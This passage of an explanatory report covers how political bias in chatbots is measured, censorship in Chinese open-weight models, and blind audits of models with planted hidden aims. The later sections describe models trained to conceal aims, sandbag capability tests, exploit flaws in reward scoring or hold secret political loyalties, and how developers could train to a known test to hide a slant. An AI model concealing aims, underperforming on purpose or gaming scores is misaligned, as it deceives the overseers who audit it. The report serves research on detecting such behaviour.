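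The effect carried over to questions unlike those in training. In one check, the researchers had the model choose between policy proposals and placed it on a scale where Kamala Harris is at −9.6 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Retraining moved it from −8.1 to −5.0. In another, they estimated how many people of a given political orientation the model would trade for a fixed number of moderates. Before retraining, the model's valuations typically differed from equal value by a factor of about 28; afterward, the factor was about 5.

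A system prompt was much less effective. Anthropic includes instructions on political even-handedness in the system prompt for Claude on its website, and the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without that prompt. With it, Claude became more balanced, mainly by becoming more cautious. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4, so the average of the two hardly changed.

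### The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI run on themselves

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) introduced an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts cover nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether both requests in a pair get equally deep, engaged and well-supported answers. Two other scores measure how often the model mentions opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

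In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, the scores were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic describes the first four as similar. The comparison may have favoured some models, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic used system prompts where they were public and acknowledges that a prompt can noticeably change the result.

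Anthropic has kept running the test on new models. At the end of June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of two earlier models and refused 4.7 percent of the prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The score rose because the newer model treated requests for funny political stories and for persuasion more fairly. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent.

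OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer on its own for five faults: belittling the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

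The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that bias in the GPT-5 models was about 30 percent lower. The models answered neutral and mildly slanted questions nearly objectively but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI left web search out of the test, so the results don't cover bias in the choice of sources.

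OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If, for example, one answer in a thousand were political, almost a tenth of the political answers could still be biased. The share of political answers that are biased would be a more useful number.

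### What a company's own score is worth

A company that tests its own chatbot chooses the topics, the grader, the settings and whether to publish. It also has an interest in a good result. The result may still be accurate, but a company that had deliberately slanted its chatbot would be unlikely to publish a test that exposed it.

Publishing the test makes the score more credible. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, and Phan's team ran them on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82 and Grok 4.3 scored 53. This outside test confirmed that Claude scores highly, but Claude did not score higher than OpenAI's model. Grok 4.3 scored far below Grok 4's 96 percent, but the teams used different graders, so a change in Grok may not account for the whole drop.

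OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions. Others can use these to build a similar test, but not to check OpenAI's numbers exactly.

Rerunning a test can also catch ordinary mistakes. Anthropic first reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28 percent of answers, then corrected this to 35 percent eleven days later. In June 2026, Anthropic made a small change to how it processed answers, which slightly altered the scores of earlier models. A reader comparing scores across two of its reports could mistake such a difference for a change in a model's politics.

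But a rerun measures only what the original test measures. The Claude model that scored 90 percent on Anthropic's test averaged 52 on the CAIS test. Qwen3-14B scored 82 percent on Anthropic's test before any retraining, but had the lowest sentiment score in the CAIS results. Anthropic's test mostly checks whether a model gives both sides a proper answer, while the CAIS sentiment score penalises much subtler differences in language. Readers therefore need to know what a company's test counts as bias to interpret its percentage.

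### Unequal pairs

Many of the pairs are arguably mismatched. The CAIS list pairs Karl Marx with Adam Smith, systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. If one member of a pair has a worse record, a truthful chatbot should describe it less favourably, and the test would count that as bias. OpenAI's versions of a question differ in content as well as slant. Its mildly liberal question on immigration is about why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border.

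Badly matched questions are less of a problem when models are compared with each other instead of with a perfect score. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 answered the same 50 pairs of questions, so bad pairings alone can't explain why one scored almost twice as high for sentiment as the other. The comparison doesn't show which model is right, though.

Researchers can also construct better pairs. *Poli-Bias* (2026) presents models with legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, and uses control pairs to establish a baseline. Because the legal facts are equivalent, differences between the countries' records do less to justify different analyses. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between the main pairs and the controls. They rejected the scenario's premise for one country but accepted it for the other in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of the main pairs, compared with at most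 2.8 percent for other models. The method suits legal questions, where researchers can invent the facts, but it would be harder to write fictional versions of Obama and Reagan who differ only in party.

### Slanted graders

The grader is usually a language model too, so it may have its own slant. A left-leaning grader might rate a left-leaning answer as neutral and penalise the matching right-leaning answer.

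Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

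Phan and colleagues had four models grade the same answers. The retrained Qwen came first under every grader, which is good evidence that its improvement was real. The ranking of the six commercial models in this check changed with the grader, although the paper says the ranking of models stayed the same under all four. GPT-5.5 ranked first among the commercial models when it was the grader and fourth under each of the other three. Claude Opus 4.7, however, ranked itself last.

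If most language models share a slant, several models used as graders can agree and all be wrong in the same direction. People from both parties would be a better check, though slower and more expensive. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users judged the answers and overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

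### The dispute over what neutral means

Even with perfect pairs and graders, people would disagree about which answers are unbiased. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) cites Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Governments have begun to write definitions, but these do not settle the disagreement.

A Washington Post test in June 2026 shows how much the results depend on the definition of balance. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to the models behind several popular chatbots and counted an answer as balanced if it gave both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43.3 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most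 major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

The Post had limited answers to 30 words and asked for language suited to a 14-year-old. An independent replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, used the same instructions and got similar results, then removed the instructions step by step.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
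|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

The first two changes make the test more realistic, since few users ask for 30-word answers. The last is about what counts as neutral. The replication kept only questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed a question about conquering territory for its resources, where the Post had treated "yes" as the right-wing answer. Most Republicans would probably agree that opposing conquest is not left-wing, but the 30 percent cut-off is itself a judgement call.

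Some slant remained. When the replication scored the overall leaning of each answer, including its framing and final recommendation, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were at least slightly left of centre, most of them only moderately. For Claude, 15.8 percent were centre-left and 81.1 percent were even-handed. It is evidently much easier for a model to present both sides' arguments than to avoid favouring one.

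According to the replication, a model that reports expert opinion on tariffs or climate change will look left-wing in the United States. Requiring equal treatment on such topics could make the answers less accurate. The CAIS list of techniques includes "false balance", presenting a fringe view as the equal of a consensus, so its grader has to decide when unequal treatment is the honest choice.

The political centre also differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study done before Sweden's autumn 2026 election. Researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared the texts with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Several come from developers whose models look left-leaning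 in American tests. A company that moved such a model to the American centre might well move it right of the Swedish centre.

Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write two texts and rewarded the midpoint between them as balanced. They acknowledge that the midpoint shifts if one text is more extreme, and that it may not be the position most people accept. As an alternative, they suggest aiming for the recommendations of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that studies a question before deciding. A developer could state either target in its model spec.

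### Training to a known test

A developer can easily train a model to do well on a published test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers generated 3,240 new prompt pairs from the categories in Anthropic's test and trained a model on them to make it more even-handed. A developer who wanted to hide a bias could use the same method to get a good score while leaving the model slanted on subjects the test doesn't cover.

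Phan's retrained Qwen rose from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's test without being trained on the test's prompts. That suggests a good score can come from a general improvement, not just from memorised answers. However, the two tests have similar requirements, and both concentrate on American politics and single questions. Neither would detect a chatbot that becomes less helpful after a user reveals a political opinion halfway through a long conversation.

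Auditors can make it harder to train models to pass the test by keeping some topics secret, replacing them regularly and varying the wording. This makes the test less open, because outsiders can't check the secret questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and old questions but withhold the current ones. The test will need to change in some such way anyway, since a score of 98.3 percent leaves almost no room to distinguish between good models.

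### Why a slant does not prove intent

Many models lean left, including some whose owners want them to lean right. In 2025, Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* placed every popular model it tested left of centre, even Grok, which was also harsher on Musk's companies than any other model. The Decoder reports that in the Post's 2026 test, both Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, leaned left more often than not. Gab had no reason to secretly make a conservative chatbot lean left, which suggests that owners find this lean hard to remove.

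*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* suggests several unintended causes of left-wing bias. Models learn to treat academic journals and mainstream news as reliable. Companies serve the same model worldwide, so it picks up views on subjects such as public healthcare that are ordinary abroad but left-wing in America. Developers mostly live in liberal areas, where a left-leaning answer may look neutral. Training against racist abuse may also make a model avoid ordinary conservative opinions that appear near such abuse online. These are plausible guesses that the replication did not test separately.

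Part of a model's measured slant can also come from the test itself. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a popular political quiz to eight open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, in 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording and format. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected their scores.

A slant that differs from the common pattern is more suspicious. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted. Grok was also the exception in the Swedish study, where it differed mainly on migration, crime and gender. Shared training text is a poor explanation for a slant found in only one company's model, especially on a few heated subjects, but an unplanned difference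 in fine-tuning could still produce it. Musk's public complaints and the wording of xAI's prompts are better evidence of intent in Grok's case.

Published scores can also change what a company is responsible for. A slant the company doesn't know about is unintended, but once its own test has found one, leaving it in place is a decision, even though nobody put it there on purpose. That is still different from hidden political tuning, particularly if the company has tried to remove the slant and failed. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, quotes Ceren Budak, who studies online platforms at the university. She wants companies to be clearer about the values in their systems so that "we know what we are using". A company that published both its target and its latest scores would find it much harder to pass off a deliberate slant as an accident.

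## Models with public weights and undisclosed training

When a model's weights are public, auditors can examine more than its answers. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that anyone can run such a model outside the developer's app and modify it. The companies have not published the text, example answers and scoring rules they used to train the models.

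These models are a useful test of partial openness because China's rules on political content are public, while the companies do not describe how they train their models to comply.

### China's content rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China to uphold "the Core Socialist Values". The measures ban content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with obscenity, support for terrorism and false information. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese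 LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Companies must not train on a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard's suggested method for checking compliance includes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones.

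A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail. To get a model to pass, a company has to train it to discuss the subject in an acceptable way, which is a reason to alter its answers as well as make it refuse some questions. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard.

Each company compiles its own test questions and list of at least 10,000 keywords. The standard requires it to give users summary information about its models and algorithms, but nothing more detailed. Regulators can learn much more, because the Interim Measures require a company to explain its training data and labelling rules when inspectors ask. The inspectors must keep its trade secrets confidential.

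The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a programmer in Brazil who downloads Qwen's weights and runs the model at home. Any political restriction this programmer encounters comes from the weights.

### Refusals and altered answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. Many concerned events and people that Chinese censors had suppressed online. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the time and an older model, BaiChuan, 60 percent. Models from outside China refused less than 3 percent of the time.

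Users may not notice a false answer, whereas a refusal shows them that something is missing. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by models trained on little text about the subject.

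Several comparisons suggest that Chinese training text alone does not explain the difference. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller. Language, whether Chinese or English, also affected a model's refusals much less than its country of origin did. A version of ChatGLM from before the rules took effect in August 2023 refused only 10 percent of the time, though its academic origins might also explain the low rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals, and most of their models date from 2023.

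The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with newer models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

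CAISI has an interest in the results of its tests, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its finding is consistent with the academic ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, used a larger set of questions and found that Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

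A gap between languages is weak evidence of deliberate tuning, since Waight and colleagues found a similar one in commercial models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided this problem by keeping the language the same and changing the country. They wrote 72 lawful, nonviolent political requests, such as for help organising a petition, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao.

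| Models | Refused when about China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi supplied an organising plan when the petition was for a Canadian city, but refused and pointed the user to official channels when it was for Chinese cities. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise the same.

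The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people, even in support of a government (54 percent), than requests that only criticised one (42 percent). Earlier research had found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people. American models showed milder versions of both patterns, so ordinary safety training may partly explain them.

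In Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23 percent of the models' answers were now evasive, compared with 2 percent in English, often because they hedged heavily or recommended official channels. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how open the models were in Chinese. Evasive and false answers fit the definition of hidden political tuning better than refusals do, because users get no sign that a restriction has affected the answer.

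### The company's app and the downloaded model

Liu and colleagues could not tell whether a refusal came from a model's weights or from a filter on the company's servers. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) examined the filters. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the data the services sent to their browser.

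The filters could act before the model answered, after a web search, or while the answer was appearing. Out of 240 questions, counting each language separately, Kimi's service blocked 117 at least once, DeepSeek's blocked 88 and Qwen's blocked 62. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly answered that Xi Jinping does, but the service replaced the answer with a content warning. That restriction was therefore in the service and not in the weights.

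*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that put 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 through the company's API. In some cases the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Such a filter is better evidence of intent than a slanted answer, because somebody has to build it on purpose, whereas a slant can be an accident of training.

Downloading a model's weights bypasses the company's filters but does not remove every restriction. According to CEIAS, the study R1dacted found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that researchers ran themselves.

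A model can also be subject to both kinds of restriction. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 Max answered some questions by calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", but the server returned only an error for "Is Taiwan a country?" Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 both scored 0 out of 10 in Chinese and in English. The benchmark counts answers that take Beijing's position as failures, so its scores partly measure which side a model takes in a dispute.

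### Four versions of one model and the war in Ukraine

The language of a question can affect a model's answers on subjects other than China. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian but endorsed some Kremlin claims in Russian. An experiment with other open-weight models suggests that DeepSeek's developers may not have intended this.

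In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. Lapa and MamayLM, which was made by the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, are for Ukrainian users, and Saiga is for Russian users. Since all four share the same base, differences between their answers should come from the fine-tuning.

The researchers chose ten claims that the Russian state uses to justify the war, for example that Ukrainians and Russians are one people, or that the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 were an American coup. For each claim, the model had to divide 100 percent between the factual position and the Russian one. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, once as a structured historical analysis and once as a casual question, which gave 240 results. They used no system prompt and turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words.

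In the Russian-language analyses, the Russian model, Saiga, was the most resistant to Russian claims and the Ukrainian model, Lapa, was the least, the reverse of what one might expect. Saiga's average rate of giving the factual position was 78 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for MamayLM, 70 percent for Gemma and 50.5 percent for Lapa. Lapa was 9.5 points below the four-model average in English, 12 below in Ukrainian and 18.5 below in Russian. Saiga was above average in all three languages, most of all in Russian.

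Lapa and Saiga differed most on the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime". In Russian, Lapa gave the factual position 30 percent and Saiga gave it 95 percent, although both listed much the same facts. Saiga classed the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa presented them as one side of a debate among historians.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga may have learned from Russian-language journalism and scholarship that rebuts these claims, while Lapa's training text may have been mostly literature and everyday language. They did not examine the training text, so this is a guess.

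The percentages are not very reliable. In one Russian-language analysis, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, then gave that position only 35 percent. When asked casually, it gave 75 percent. The sample of ten claims is also small, and repeating each question five times added no information because the percentages never changed.

Lapa was made for Ukrainians, so its developers are very unlikely to sympathise with Moscow, but someone who saw only its answers in Russian might suspect that they did.

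### What anyone can do with the weights

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can download a copy that stays the same, so today's answers will still be a valid baseline in a year. The auditor can also test the copy without the developer noticing. NIST, for example, ran its own copy of DeepSeek V4 on cloud processors to measure the model's abilities.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to find differences between models by comparing their features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable subject or behaviour. The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and tested its effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and media freedom in China. Such a feature helps show how a model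 produces a slant, but the model could have acquired it from state media in its training text or from deliberate fine-tuning.

People who dislike a model's slant can try to remove it by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a less direct method, in which CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A DeepSeek model had answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the new model answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one that was not, and concluded that the new model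 had not inherited the censorship. The company tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship disappeared. It also sells models made with this technique from non-Chinese models, so it has some interest in the result.

Retraining a copy does not help people who use the original app. It also works best on restrictions that somebody has already noticed, and refusals are easier to notice than steering. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, from the newsletter underreportedchina, gives an example from the China Media Project, a research group. When asked to recommend programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, Kimi steered the user toward an initiative with links to Hong Kong. The group calls this "soft propaganda". A developer who retrained Kimi only to stop it from refusing questions might leave such recommendations unchanged.

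### What the weights do not reveal

The published rules and their enforcement are the best evidence of who wanted Chinese models to have a slant, and why. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese internet regulator as saying that, during a 2025 campaign, BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

Even with this evidence, the cause of a particular refusal is uncertain. Liu and colleagues offer three explanations for why Chinese models refuse so much harmless criticism. Companies may restrict too much as a precaution, ordinary safety training may also make models refuse political requests, or the training text may be slanted. They ruled out an inability to distinguish criticism from organising, because three of the models, when asked only to classify the requests, correctly labelled 95 percent of the purely critical ones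 as not mobilising anyone.

DeepSeek's disclosures about its data do not settle the question. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company states that it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Outsiders cannot search those pages for missing events, and the statement does not cover the examples used in fine-tuning.

The Chinese models are hard to reconcile with the argument that openness deters political tuning. Anyone can test the weights, so the restrictions are almost certain to be exposed, yet they remain. A company that removed them from its service in China could lose the right to operate there, while exposure seems to have done little harm to business abroad. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

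### Projects that also publish their data and code

A few projects publish their training data and code along with the weights. Two of the best known are OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Both also release intermediate versions of the model saved during training.

If outsiders found a political slant in one of these models, they could search the training text for its source, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX. They could read the fine-tuning examples and compare saved versions of the model to find out when the slant appeared. They could also repeat part of the training without the suspicious documents to see whether the slant went away. Researchers have tested how well auditors with this kind of access can find an aim planted in a model.

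Someone who wanted to secretly tune such a model would have to either publish the slanted examples or leave them out of the release. Leaving them out could work, because most outsiders can't afford to retrain a large model from scratch to check the release.

Published data also do not show why the developers made their choices. Apertus, for example, leaves out websites whose owners have opted out of AI training. If most of the newspapers that opted out were on one side of politics, the model could end up with a slant its developers did not intend.

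## Blind audits of models with a planted aim

If auditors find nothing wrong with a chatbot, either it has no hidden aim or their methods missed it. A blind audit tests those methods. Researchers train a hidden aim into a model, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Because the researchers know the aim, they can measure how often auditors succeed and how much each kind of access helps. Researchers could not measure either from the Grok and Gemini incidents.

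Most of the planted aims are not political, but the auditors' task is much the same as with hidden political tuning. They have to find a deliberate change without knowing what it is or when it affects the model's behavior.

The researchers also have to prevent shortcuts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors did not know which models these were or how the other team had trained them. The rules also barred them from identifying the public model each one came from, because they could then have compared its scores with the original's. Outsiders who examine a commercial chatbot are in a similar position, since they rarely have a copy from before the suspected change.

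### Four human teams and an AI auditor

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the aim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* says that auditors succeeded only with access to the model's weights and training data, and that the team that could only ask the model questions failed. It adds that most outside auditors can only ask questions.

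One team's failure is weak evidence that access helps, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. But people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. So Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI auditors that can start from scratch as often as researchers like.

One of these auditors could chat with Marks's model, search its training data and read its internal activity. In one example, the auditor saw signs in the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. In single runs, the auditor found the underlying aim 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent.

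Pooling helps less than one might expect. If ten independent runs each had a 13 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But somebody has to pick the right answer out of ten, and copies of the same AI system probably make similar mistakes. The 42 percent may also overstate the auditor's ability, because Anthropic developed the auditor on the same model that it used for the test.

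Another of Anthropic's AI auditors was given a specific behaviour to look for and only had to write a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. The two auditors worked on different models, so their success rates are not directly comparable, but having a specific target evidently makes the task much easier.

### A larger set of planted aims

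Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden aims, and trained them not to reveal the aim when asked. Two of the aims are plainly political. Some models slightly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others express scepticism about regulating AI when a user mentions specific legislation.

An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

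| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Runs that found the aim |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many questions with the start of the answer already written | No | 51.6% |
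| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's answers, but the tester must control the exact text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Someone testing a public chatbot on its website would get a result closer to the 35.5 percent in the first row.

In the models that oppose AI regulation, the slant was easy to see once the auditor asked about the right subject, and the tools helped it do that. By chatting alone with one version, the auditor found the aim in only 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that lists the subjects active inside the model, it found the aim in 8 runs, because the list included AI regulation and the auditor then asked about AI policy. Two of the answer-based tools raised the figure to 15.

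More information sometimes made the auditor worse. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. The auditor's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the aim into the model. Averaged over all tools, it ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

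All 56 models had a planted aim, so these rates don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. The auditor had ten guesses per run, so it could name several aims that a model didn't have and still score a success.

### What access to the weights adds

In AuditBench, tools that needed the weights did worse than the best tools that didn't. This may reflect the limits of the tools of early 2026 more than the value of the weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better way of steering models toward honesty. With this method, the auditor succeeded 83 to 91 percent of the time on two groups of AuditBench models, compared with 42 to 44 percent with no steering and 35 to 39 percent with the original tool. Both groups were of a type that auditors generally find easier.

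*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating the numbers that make up a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One AI model describes the numbers in words, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers.

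AI auditors were better at finding the cause of the misbehaviour in Marks's model with this tool than without it. They could succeed without seeing the training data, so the weights alone can be enough, at least for that model. The tool's descriptions are not fully reliable. For example, it may wrongly describe a text that mentions a historical dynasty as naming a particular king. The researchers therefore looked for recurring themes and checked them by other methods.

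They also used the tool to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. An outsider who saw only the Russian replies might have suspected foreign interference, but the researchers had access to the weights and training data and found evidence of an ordinary mistake.

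Auditors who are allowed to fine-tune a model can look for a hidden behaviour by measuring how quickly the model learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small share of the weights change. A model that already had the behaviour in some hidden form learned it faster than one that did not. The researchers made five pairs of models that tests of their answers alone could not tell apart. When they let 5 percent of the weights change, they could identify the model with the hidden behaviour in every pair.

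The training examples only need to be related to the hidden aim. For the AuditBench model that opposes AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed safety checks and favoured releasing powerful AI quickly. An auditor could therefore train a separate copy of a chatbot to praise each party and compare how quickly the copies learn. But a model with an unintended lean to the left would presumably also learn left-wing advocacy faster, so the result would not show that the bias was deliberate. The team has not yet compared its method with others in a realistic audit.

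### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits that relied only on a model's answers missed its narrow loyalty to one politician when the auditors didn't know which politician it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. An AI system that read the training data picked out planted examples.

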